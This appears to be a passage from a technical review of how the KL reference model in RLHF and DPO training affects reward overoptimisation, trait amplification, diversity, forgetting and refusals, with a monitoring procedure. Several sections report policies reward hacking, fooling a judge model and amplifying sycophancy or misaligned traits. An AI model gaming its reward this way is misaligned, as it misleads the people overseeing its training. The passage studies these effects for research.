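The earlier example with three responses shows how, this time with the forward KL.

| | Two rounds at β = 1 | Fixed reference at β = 0.5 |
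|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Better answer | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| Exploit | 87.4% | 80.3% |

With a fixed reference, the better answer stays less common than the ordinary one however small β is. After one reset, it is a third more common than the ordinary one. A single round with a forward-KL penalty therefore can't reproduce the result of two rounds, which resembles the finding that no fixed β matched resets. Real training applies the penalty token by token and never reaches these optima, so the example shows only that the forward-KL penalty could explain that finding. Repeating the Pythia 1B comparison with a correct reverse-KL gradient would test this explanation.

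The number of training steps is another possible confound. Resets need long runs, and the paper doesn't state how long each fixed-reference run in its main comparison lasted. The comparison at step 1,200 partly reduces this concern for Pythia 1B, since both runs had taken the same number of steps. NVIDIA's other confound, clearing the optimiser state, is probably absent here because the paper describes resetting only the reference.

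Chance is harder to rule out because the summarisation results come without error bars or repeated seeds. With resets, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model ended slightly below the 1-billion-parameter one, which suggests that differences of a couple of points mean little. Gains of 16 points are too big to dismiss as chance, but they all depend on one gold model, which both labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

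### The advantage disappears on general instructions

The same team also tried resets on AlpacaFarm, the general-instruction task where they had found that the KL penalty worked better than no penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results.

| Qwen 2.5 policy | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

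The gains of up to 16 points did not appear on AlpacaFarm, and at 3 billion parameters resets did worse. One reason may be that resets had little time to take effect. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for two resets at 200 steps per round, and the 1.5B runs lasted at most 1,000. Also, if the fixed-reference runs on TL;DR continued past their best point, early stopping would have removed that disadvantage on AlpacaFarm.

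For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the whole pipeline twice more, with new SFT and reward models each time. Compared with training without resets, training with resets scored 2.8 points lower in one pipeline, 0.5 lower in another and 3.9 higher in the third. The averages were 30.6% with resets and 30.4% without. Resets did better only in the pipeline with the most accurate reward model, which counts against the idea that they protect a policy from a bad reward model, though three pipelines are too few to settle it.

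So the large effect comes from one task, and the team's second task doesn't reproduce it. Summaries are short, the TL;DR reward model had several times more training pairs, and the judge was different. Any of these differences could matter.

### Updating the reference in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on losses that use no reward model in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They call their version of DPO TR-DPO, after the "trust region", the area around the current reference within which the policy can move. A soft update mixes the policy into the reference after every step, with weight α on the policy, which makes the reference an EMA of the policy. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. They also changed IPO and KTO, two related losses, in the same way.

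The argument starts from a known problem with DPO. The loss is lowered only by widening the margin between the preferred and the rejected response, and in practice the probability of both often falls. Some of the lost probability goes to text unlike anything in the training data. As the margin grows, the loss also flattens, so its gradient becomes too small to do much to reverse the fall. Updating the reference resets the margin, which is measured relative to the reference, to zero and restores the loss's curvature. This is compatible with the flat-peaks argument, which is about the reward around a finished policy rather than the DPO loss during training.

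A toy problem illustrates how probability can leak to sequences outside the preference pair. A tiny recurrent network generates one of nine possible sequences. The team fine-tuned it on three of them, then trained it with DPO on a single preference between two of those three. Over 100 seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability onto the seven sequences outside the pair. Both versions of TR-DPO lowered the probability of those seven and raised that of the preferred sequence. KTO showed no leak with either kind of reference, so the toy problem doesn't explain any benefit from updating the reference in KTO.

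In a more informative test, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and TR-DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using several values of β. They measured the KL from the SFT model and had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The methods scored about the same at low KL, but at higher KL DPO's quality declined while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. Since both methods were trained at several values of β, a weaker penalty alone can't explain the difference.

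Two runs in that experiment fit the β/i formula surprisingly well. DPO with β at 0.01 and TR-DPO with β at 0.03 ended equally far from the SFT model. With τ at 512, one pass over the 160,800 training pairs at a batch size of 128 takes about 1,256 steps, or three rounds, so β/i in the last round is 0.03/3, or 0.01. The soft update also ended at that distance with β at 0.03, so the match may be partly luck. Both the preferred and the rejected responses kept more of their probability under TR-DPO, which supports the idea that less probability had shifted to other responses.

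### How large the benefit is

The main results are for Llama 3 8B. When training started from a model the team had fine-tuned themselves, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, the figures were 15.9%, 21.3% and 20.2%. When training started from Meta's instruction-tuned model, the gains over DPO were only about 3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and within the margin of error on Arena-Hard.

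Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO baseline from an earlier paper, whose set-up they copied, rather than rerunning it. Their sweep over update speeds suggests that their set-up closely matched the original. The score rose steadily from 20.3% to 27.7% as the interval between hard updates, τ, shrank from 256 steps to 32. But a run at τ = 32 contains about fifteen rounds, and the paper's β sweep covers Pythia, not Llama 3. A lower fixed β might have achieved part of the same gain. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that lowering β for two other models improved scores on this benchmark, but only up to a point.

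With soft updates at α = 0.1, the reference should trail the policy by about nine steps, much as it would with a reset about every 20 steps. Yet that run scored 17.2%, no better than a fixed reference, and the score reached 27.3% only at α = 0.8. One possible cause is rounding. If the code stores the reference at low precision, a tenth of a tiny weight change can round to nothing, and the reference barely moves. When using a small α, it is worth checking that the reference's weights are changing.

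The best settings also differ between models. Updating the reference every 32 steps worked well for Llama 3, but on Pythia 2.8B, even a 64-step interval lost 51.0% of dialogue comparisons with ordinary DPO and won 29.6%. An α of 0.9 and intervals below 16 steps made training unstable.

The benefit is much less clear on the two Pythia tasks, dialogue and TL;DR. Across three model sizes and both kinds of update, TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost in eight of twelve cases. On TL;DR at 2.8 billion parameters, the hard update won 237 comparisons and lost 210, but two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in five. A pass over the TL;DR pairs takes about 573 steps at the listed batch size, so a reset at step 512 leaves only about 60 steps, when the learning rate has almost finished decaying. The new reference therefore probably accounts for little of any difference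 between those two runs.

This makes the near-zero effect that Ackermann and colleagues found for TR-DPO less surprising. In their TL;DR comparison, TR-DPO changed the win rate relative to DPO by −0.4 and −1.4 points for the two Pythia models and by +1.2 and +1.8 for the two Qwen models. They suggest that DPO has no separate reward model and therefore no sharp peaks for resets to avoid. But TR-DPO helped Llama 3, which it shouldn't have done if that were the full explanation. A simpler possibility is that their DPO runs never moved far enough for overoptimisation to set in, since Gorbatovski and colleagues saw no difference at low KL. The update interval may also have suited these models poorly. Ackermann and colleagues don't report which settings they tried for TR-DPO.

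Neither explanation accounts for both sets of results. The flat-peaks argument applies only to methods with a reward model, and DPO doesn't have one. The leak of probability comes from training on a fixed set of responses, and Ackermann and colleagues point out that it doesn't occur in GRPO, where the policy learns from its own samples. Resetting the reference may therefore help for different reasons in the two settings.

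### Whether a moving reference carries errors forward

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) argues that updating the reference every round makes repeated rounds of DPO fragile when some preference labels are wrong, because errors from earlier rounds have already shifted the model that serves as the reference.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a reward model ranked them, and the team swapped a random share of the labels before the next round. The previous policy served as the reference. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the results with the SFT model's responses.

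| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The policy improved every round with clean labels, but when 10% of the labels were swapped, it peaked in the second round. The 1.8-point fall after that could be chance on a test set of 1,000 prompts. But with the same swapped labels, the win rate on prompts from a different dataset also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%, so the decline is probably real.

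In the 50% row, three rounds of training barely hurt the policy, even though half the labels are wrong and so carry no information. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise builds up, because random errors that accumulated from round to round should do the most damage here. The result agrees with the earlier algebra, in which a moving reference adds up the rewards from every round, because fresh random errors largely cancel in the sum. In the 70% row, most labels are wrong, so the summed reward favors worse responses and the policy gets steadily worse.

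Labelling errors are more dangerous when they repeat every round. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained one preference model on noisy labels and used it to label the new responses in all three rounds. With clean data, the average win rate against two sets of comparison responses rose from 41.2% to 61.8% and then 72.7%. With 30% of the labels wrong, it rose from 40.9% to 54.4%, but with 45% wrong, it fell from 19.3% to 11.3%. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that developers should worry less about random labelling mistakes than about a reward model that makes the same mistakes every round.

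The same paper suggests that gains people might credit to a moving reference may come instead from a separately trained preference model. Iterative methods usually have such a model, and it judges responses more accurately than the one implicit in DPO. Ordinary DPO on the original pairs scored 63.3%, compared with 72.7% after three iterative rounds. When Zhang and colleagues trained DPO on the same pairs but used the separate model's estimated probabilities alongside the labels, it scored 68.0%. That is about half of the iterative improvement, achieved without new responses or a change of reference.

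Fu and Xue build the reference from all the policies so far, including the SFT model, rather than from the last round alone. They average the policies' weights and use the preference data to learn how much each policy should count. With 10% of labels swapped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%, and a plain average reached 63.7%. The method also raised the win rate with clean labels, from 63.9% to 70.8%, so protection from noise can't be the only reason it works. Including the SFT model keeps the reference closer to where training began, and that alone might help. Testing this would require a run that keeps the SFT model as the reference for all three rounds, which the experiment doesn't include.

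Some runs may fail whichever choice is made. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared ways of choosing the policy that starts each round, and in some seeds the policy overoptimised so badly that the method being tested never recovered it. Most set-ups that update the reference each round use the round's starting policy as the new reference, so after such a failure the KL penalty would keep the policy close to an overoptimised one. An average over seeds can hide these failures, and a single run per setting, as in the TL;DR comparison, can't show how often they happen.

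## How the choice of reference changes the model's behaviour

A model can win more comparisons while its answers become more flattering, more alike or less careful about harmful requests. The choice of reference could affect all three, because the KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to the reference's. But most experiments on behaviour measure how far a model has moved from its starting point and don't compare references, so they give only indirect evidence about which to choose.

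### Traits that grow from cycle to cycle

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on its own outputs strengthens a tendency it already has. (Repeating an idempotent operation has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits: superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), misanthropy, hopelessness, sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, or a habit of giving risky financial advice ("misalignment"). GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, both for coherence and for the strength of the trait. Most were everyday questions, such as how to make friends. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial seeded level in the fourth cycle or later.

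The experiments that involve a reference used DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with four of the traits. In the first cycle, the model trained on 100 pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one came from the initial model. In every later cycle, the latest model generated the preferred responses and the initial model generated the rejected ones, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. The experiments tested 40, 80, 120 and 160 pairs per cycle and five values of β from 0.025 to 0.4.

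When each cycle continued from the latest model, the lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, across a sixteenfold range of β. This fits the algebra for a moving reference, where a larger β shortens each round's movement but doesn't limit the total. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all.

When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the lucky and misanthropy scores stayed roughly level. Roe and colleagues then tried harder to make the scores grow, using a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle. The lucky score rose somewhat but stopped rising after the second cycle.

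Most of the models that became luckier still wrote coherent answers. Coherence fell sharply in three runs, all with a β of 0.025 or 0.05 and at least 120 pairs per cycle. In other runs, the damage was easier to miss. In a representative DPO run, the coherence score dropped only a little, but by the fourth cycle the average sentence had become very short. The bliss model, for instance, answered in strings of brief reassurances.

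The trait grew much less often without preference pairs. When the team repeatedly fine-tuned base models on documents that earlier models had written, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs. It also grew in some runs that used chat answers, but those results usually did not replicate. When the team repeated those runs from the same seeded model with new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in one of 170.

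### Whether the reference or the starting weights caused the growth

The DPO result is weaker evidence against a moving reference than it looks, because the two conditions differ in their starting weights as well as their reference. The reference was always the model that the cycle started from, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

| Each cycle starts from | Reference is the initial model | Reference is the latest model |
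|---|---|---|
| Initial model | Trait mostly level | Not tested |
| Latest model | Not tested | Trait grows |

The most useful missing experiment would start each cycle from the latest model but keep the initial model as the reference. The accumulated training would be responsible if the trait kept growing, and the moving reference would be responsible if the trait levelled off.

The DPO loss gives some idea of what to expect, because a pair's weight falls as the policy's margin rises above the reference's. A moving reference puts the weight back to 0.5 at the start of every cycle. With the initial model as the reference, the latest model wrote the preferred responses and the reference wrote the rejected ones, so the average gap between the two margins at the start of a cycle is

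KL( latest ‖ initial ) + KL( initial ‖ latest )

The further the model has moved, the less each new pair counts. If both divergences are 11 nats, the gap is 22 nats. With β at 0.1, the weight is then 0.10, a fifth of its value under the moving reference. With β at 0.025 it is 0.37, so the choice of reference would make much less difference. The missing experiment therefore needs to include the larger values of β, or it could show no effect only because the penalty was weak.

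The comparison also has to control for the amount of training. At two pairs per update, a continued model gets 400 updates over five cycles of 160 pairs, while a restarted model gets only 80. The run with 600 pairs partly addresses this, since the trait still levelled off with 300 updates per cycle. Running several seeds per setting would also help. Comparing models at the same KL divergence from the initial model would show whether the choice of reference matters beyond how far it lets the model move.

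One side experiment suggests that continuing from the latest weights isn't enough by itself. The team fine-tuned a single Qwen3-4B-Instruct model on its own documents, cycle after cycle, without restarting it, and found no significant growth. This training has no reference, but unlike DPO it also has no rejected responses to push the model away from, so the comparison is loose.

The labels in the DPO experiment were also unusually one-sided. They favoured the trait in every cycle, and a moving reference accumulates this kind of repeated error. Real users would probably soon object to extreme superstition, but they might not object to flattery. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for this kind of growth, although they didn't include it in the DPO runs.

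### Diversity of responses

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Researchers call the extreme form mode collapse. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early, careful measurement of this loss of diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with the SFT model as a fixed reference and β set to 0.05. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how many distinct word sequences the summaries contained, how similar their meanings were, and how often their sentences contradicted or implied one another.

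The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's in word sequences and meaning, but a measure based on contradiction showed no meaningful difference. Picking the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model didn't cause the same loss of variety in word sequences and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain it. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. In initial tests on general instructions, there was no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

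A fixed SFT reference therefore didn't preserve the SFT model's diversity in this task. Kirk and colleagues then raised β, expecting to lose quality and gain diversity, but both fell. This is surprising, because the optimal policy moves closer to the SFT model as β grows. Perhaps the runs ended some distance from their optimum, and the stronger penalty mostly pushed the policy towards text with very high probability under the SFT model. The study had no runs with a moving reference, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better or worse.

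*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the objective. The reward, the reference, the direction of the KL and β jointly define a target distribution, which may already be narrow. According to the paper's conference abstract, both the reverse and the forward KL tend to give concentrated targets in common settings, such as a small β or several correct answers with equal rewards. The paper argues against the common belief that the reverse KL favours one kind of answer while the forward KL covers them all.

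The formula for the best policy shows why. When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the ideal trained model keeps them in the reference's proportions, whatever β is. If the reference is the SFT model and it writes one answer 99 times as often as the other, so does the ideal trained model. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. Suppose the SFT model gives two good answers equally often, and they score 1.0 and 1.1. With β at 0.1 and a fixed reference, the higher-scoring answer gets 73% of the probability. If the reference is reset to the latest iterate between rounds, that answer gets 99.3% after five rounds.

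Resets could also reduce diversity when the rewards are exactly equal. Training uses a limited number of samples, so chance can shift the model's split between two equally good methods from 50–50 to 80–20. A fixed reference keeps pulling the split back towards 50–50, but a reset makes 80–20 the new target, and nothing in the objective corrects it afterwards. Over many rounds, one method could disappear by chance. This follows from the formula, but none of the diversity experiments here has tested it by changing only the reference.

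*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the best policy does too. The paper concludes that the best policy can't collapse onto a few actions, but the theorem guarantees only that each action's probability is above zero. The answer left with 0.7% in the example above satisfies the theorem, and would still do so after fifty rounds, when its probability would be about e^−50.

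*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes changing the reward instead. It argues that maximising the average reward itself causes collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. The paper divides each outcome's reward by the probability the policy gives that outcome, so rare successes get larger rewards. This trains the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. The answers scoring 1.0 and 1.1 would end at about 48% and 52%. Developers could then use a reference only to keep the policy near behaviour they want to preserve.

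Even a very weak KL penalty can slow the loss of entropy. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* found that a coefficient of 0.0001 helped, as did a wider upper clipping limit and an entropy bonus that switched on when needed. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the loss. The comparison didn't vary the reference, so it supports using a penalty but doesn't favour either kind of reference. The best result for a moving reference is Zhang and Ba's gain in maths problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, but their method also used a new KL estimate.

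Measures of diversity can also miss a change of character. Roe's team estimated the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a response. In the lucky runs, the branching factor rose along with the trait, so the models became less predictable word by word even as their outlook became more uniform. It fell only in the three runs that lost coherence.

### Retention of earlier abilities

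Training on a new task can damage unrelated skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of hyperparameter settings, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them substantially. They found similar results with a robot-control model.

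The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL, from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. The team found this in a toy problem small enough to train to convergence. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. A quadratic curve in the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

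Two further tests support the view that forgetting depends more on distance from the starting network than on the training method. In the toy problem, the team worked out which correct labels required the smallest KL from the starting network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. This is encouraging for developers who, like DeepSeek, fine-tune an earlier model on filtered samples from a later one.

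All of Shenfeld's reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty, so there was no reference to choose. The study provides evidence that distance from the starting model predicts forgetting, and a moving reference allows the policy to move further away. It doesn't show that the policy will do so. For rewards of 1 or 0, the paper proves that, under idealised conditions, policy gradients lead to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. In the idealised algebra, repeatedly resetting the reference leads towards the same policy, so the choice of reference may matter little for forgetting with rewards of this kind. With a learned reward model, the policy can keep increasing its reward by moving further, so a moving reference puts old abilities at more risk.

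The direction of the KL may matter as well. GRPO's usual k3 penalty roughly follows the forward KL, which was the better predictor here, so it could preserve old skills better than a correct reverse-KL penalty. But the difference between 96% and 93% is too small to settle the question.

A fixed reference doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its earlier abilities. InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty towards its SFT model, but Lambert notes in his lecture that its developers also mixed in next-token training on pretraining text to repair lower scores on public language benchmarks. The KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so mixing in other text protects abilities that those prompts never exercise.

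### Refusals and other safety training

Kirk et al. and Shenfeld et al. did not measure refusals, and Ackermann et al. and Gorbatovski et al. compared references mainly by general answer quality. The case for either reference on refusals rests mostly on the objective and on related experiments.

Suppose the SFT model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness scores a compliant answer one unit higher than a refusal, and β is 1. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, the best policy complies 2.7% of the time, however long training continues. If the reference is instead reset to the latest policy after each round, compliance rises to 6.9% after two rounds, 17% after three and 60% after five. A fixed reference keeps compliance low only if β is large enough. With β at 0.2, a single round against the SFT model also raises compliance to 60%.

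This example assumes that the training prompts include harmful requests. In a run on maths or programming they usually don't, so the penalty never directly compares the policy's refusals with the reference's. Refusals can still change, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. If refusals behave like the skills that Shenfeld's team tested, the policy should retain them better when it stays close to the SFT model on the new task. This is an extrapolation, because refusing depends on recognising the kind of request and may be easier to lose than general knowledge.

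Roe's experiment on the misalignment trait is the nearest test with a moving reference. The trait's score rose only very slightly over the DPO cycles, although every pair favoured the latest model. This suggests that a moving reference doesn't automatically make bad behaviour grow, even when the labels favour it. But the experiment used at most 160 pairs per cycle, and Roe's team say that more examples or more extreme settings might produce growth. The questions also tested whether the model gave bad advice, not whether it still refused harmful requests.

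Safe RLHF is evidence that safety can improve with a moving reference, though its cost model penalised harm directly. A moving reference compounds safety gains when the objective covers safety directly, but otherwise it removes one of the few constraints that preserve the model's earlier behaviour.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a model with refusal training and continuing reinforcement learning on helpfulness or maths, once with the SFT model as the reference and once with the reference reset to the latest iterate during training. Both runs would use the same starting weights, data and number of updates. At equal scores on the new task, the researchers would compare how often each model refuses unseen harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble them. The second measure matters because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

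### Faults inherited from the supervised model

The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose 90% of the SFT model's answers contain some bad habit, such as padding, and the reward is 0.2 lower when they do. With β at 0.1 and a fixed reference, the best policy still has the habit in 55% of its answers. Resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round reduces this to 14% after two rounds and 2.2% after three. Preserved mistakes can matter in practice, since the inaccurate paraphrasing of Ziegler's supervised summariser largely survived reinforcement learning.

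A smaller β would also have removed the padding, since three rounds at β = 0.1 match a fixed reference with β at about 0.033. NVIDIA's team reset the reference during the training that corrected how their starting model formatted puzzle answers, but their KL coefficient was so small that a fixed reference would probably have allowed the same correction.

A moving reference also removes only the faults that the reward penalises. If the reward model gives false and true claims the same score, the best policy keeps the ratio between them unchanged under either kind of reference. If the reward model scores the fault higher, resets make it more common. The lucky trait in Roe's experiment was such a fault, already present in the seeded model and favoured by every label.

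Whether a habit survives therefore depends on how much reward it earns, and the formula applies equally to padding that developers want to remove and refusals that they want to keep. Roe and colleagues suggest adding supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset between DPO cycles. The dataset could leave out the SFT model's faults and include the behaviour that developers want to preserve as the reference moves. The team haven't tested this, though Safe RLHF included a similar supervised loss in all three of its rounds.

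## Monitoring a run and deciding when to change the reference

Developers who reset the reference need to log the policy's distance from the SFT model separately, because the penalised KL measures only how far the policy has moved since the last reset. They also need some quality measures that training doesn't optimise.

### Logging two distances

For any response,

log( policy / SFT ) = log( policy / reference ) + log( reference / SFT )

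where each ratio compares two models' probabilities for the whole response. Averaging over the policy's own responses turns the left side into the KL to the SFT model, and the first term on the right into the KL to the current reference. The remaining term is the part that a log of the penalised KL leaves out. At a reset, the KL to the reference drops to zero and the remaining term grows by the same amount, so the KL to the SFT model should stay the same. If it jumps, the code has probably loaded the wrong weights. Adding up the KL from each round is no substitute, since in the earlier three-response example that total came to less than a third of the true distance.

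A workable procedure is:

1. Before the run, set aside several hundred prompts that training won't use. Include some from the training tasks, some ordinary requests and some that the model should refuse.
2. Every 100 steps or so, sample a response to each prompt at a temperature of 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. Other settings sample from a different distribution from the one whose probabilities the code records, and the average is then no longer the KL.
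3. Compute each response's log probability under the policy, the reference and the SFT model, and subtract, as in the sample code in Lambert's lecture.
4. Report the average per response, and the total log-ratio divided by the total number of tokens, for each group of prompts.

These averages are noisy. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 15 nats, its average over 500 responses has a standard error of about 0.7 nats, so a rise of half a nat is within sampling error.

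KL per response and KL per token can move in opposite directions. Suppose a 200-token response has a KL of 20 nats, or 0.1 per token, and the policy learns to add 200 tokens of padding at 0.01 nats each. The KL per response rises to 22 nats, while the KL per token falls to 0.055. Someone who logs only the per-token figure would conclude that the policy had moved back towards the SFT model.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) warns that a frozen reference can take a lot of compute because it has to process every training response in full. The second distance needs only a sample of responses. In a run that trains on 512 responses per step, measuring it on 500 responses every 100 steps takes about 1% of that compute, and the SFT model can stay on disk between measurements.

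Developers can also save a set of the SFT model's responses at the start and compute the policy's probabilities for them at each checkpoint. This gives the forward KL, which was the best predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld's experiments, and it requires no new sampling.

No single KL value reliably indicates a problem. Lambert says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, but he also presents a healthy run of OLMo 2 7B with β set to zero, where the KL rises and then fluctuates while a verifiable reward keeps increasing.

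### Checking quality independently of the reward

A second reward model can serve as a check on the one used in training. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) trained two extra reward models with different random seeds and averaged the scores of all three. This exposes errors that depend on the seed, but not errors learned from the shared data, such as a preference for long answers. A model trained on different comparisons is a better check, provided its scores are not part of the training reward. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) ran PPO for 3,000 steps against single reward models and several kinds of ensemble, under a range of KL penalties. Every version eventually showed reward hacking, and the most conservative ensembles showed it early.

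Human comparisons are the best check on a second model, but small samples detect only large changes. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 3.5 percentage points.

The most direct test of whether the reward model needs retraining is its accuracy on the policy's current responses. Ackermann and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from the policy during training, labelled them with their gold model, and measured how well the reward model predicted the labels. Without a gold model, people can label a few hundred fresh pairs instead. The result can mislead when the policy's responses have become too similar, because nearly identical responses are hard for anyone to rank. Having two people label some of the same pairs shows how much agreement is possible.

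Response length is easy to log and can help detect padding and endless repetition. In *Scaling Up RL*, a sudden rise in length was the sign that the model had stopped ending its answers. In other stages of the same recipe, longer responses accompanied better validation scores, so length alone isn't enough to distinguish useful reasoning from padding. It also helps to log the share of responses that reach the length limit without an end marker.

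A steep fall in entropy means that the policy is settling on a few answers, which also weakens GRPO's training signal because the responses in a group become alike. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that low entropy means only that a model finds its own continuations predictable, not that they are right. High entropy doesn't guarantee good results either. In NVIDIA's clipping experiments, a tighter lower limit raised entropy without improving learning, and the nonsense in Ziegler's experiments came from runs with an entropy bonus.

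**Perplexity and repetition.** Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so text that is unlikely under a model has high perplexity. Perplexity under the SFT model detects strange wording but can miss repetition. Suppose a response repeats an odd 20-token sentence ten times. The first copy might average 3 nats per token and the later copies only 0.05, because the SFT model can predict them from the context. The whole response then averages 0.345 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.4, far below the 7.4 of ordinary text at 2 nats per token. KL can also miss repetition, because the later copies are easy to predict for both the policy and the reference.

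Roe and colleagues therefore also compute perplexity on short blocks, without showing the model any earlier text:

block perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p( token | earlier tokens in the same block ) )

where n is the number of tokens in the block. With blocks of 20 tokens, every copy of the sentence costs about 3 nats per token again, and the perplexity is about 20. Missing context raises the figure for normal text too, so the comparison should be with the SFT model's own responses in blocks of the same size. A phrase shorter than the block can still repeat inside it. Counting the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared in the response covers that case. Roe's team also tracked sentence length and the share of emojis, which caught a model whose answers had turned almost entirely into lucky symbols.

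**Tests of ability and refusal.** Noukhovitch's team trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions with PPO and a KL penalty. The model's perplexity on real answers rose only from 4.43 to 4.62, but its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. That fall is only about five of the set's 164 problems, but the 4% rise in perplexity would not have raised concern by itself. A fixed test set like HumanEval, however, detects losses only in the abilities it covers.

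NVIDIA's validation set mixed maths, programming, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle. It included parts of the benchmarks on which the team reported final results, so using those scores to decide when to intervene could have made the results look somewhat better than they should. Developers should keep the final test separate from the validation set. The refusal tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Running refusal tests is recommended as a precaution, without experimental evidence behind it.

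The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient, and training code usually computes it anyway. In Ackermann's run with a judge model and no regularisation, it rose as the policy began to fool the judge. It also spikes after every reset, so only a rise at other times is a warning. A low norm doesn't prove that the reward is accurate, since the reward can still be wrong in a flat region. Developers should log the norm before clipping, because clipping hides large values.

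### Deciding what to change

| Readings | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out quality is rising and the other checks are steady | Keep the reference | Practice |
| Quality has stalled, the proxy is still accurate and the penalty seems to be holding the policy back | Lower β | Experiments, mostly with DPO |
| The same, but a trial reset does better than a lower β | Reset the reference | Experiments with mixed results |
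| The proxy reward is rising while the second judge's scores are flat or falling | Retrain the reward model first | Experiments support fresh labels; the trigger is practice |
| Quality, abilities or refusals have clearly fallen | Restore an earlier checkpoint | Practice, with some experimental support |

NVIDIA's team reset the reference both when scores stalled and when they fell. Treating these cases differently is safer, because a stalled policy may be a good one that the penalty is holding back, while a policy whose scores have fallen is a poor reference for the next round.

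When quality stalls, developers can get a rough idea of what a lower β would do before they train anything. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) combines the trained policy and the SFT model at generation time:

new policy(y) = SFT(y) · ( policy(y) / SFT(y) )^λ / Z

If the policy is optimal for β, the new policy is optimal for β/λ. Setting λ to 2 approximates training with half the penalty, and setting it to 0.5 approximates training with twice the penalty. Applying the formula token by token is approximate, and few policies have reached their optimum, so the test indicates which way to adjust the penalty but not the exact value. If responses improve at λ = 2, there is probably room to move further from the SFT model. If they improve at λ = 0.5, the policy has already moved too far from it, and either lowering β or resetting the reference would worsen the problem.

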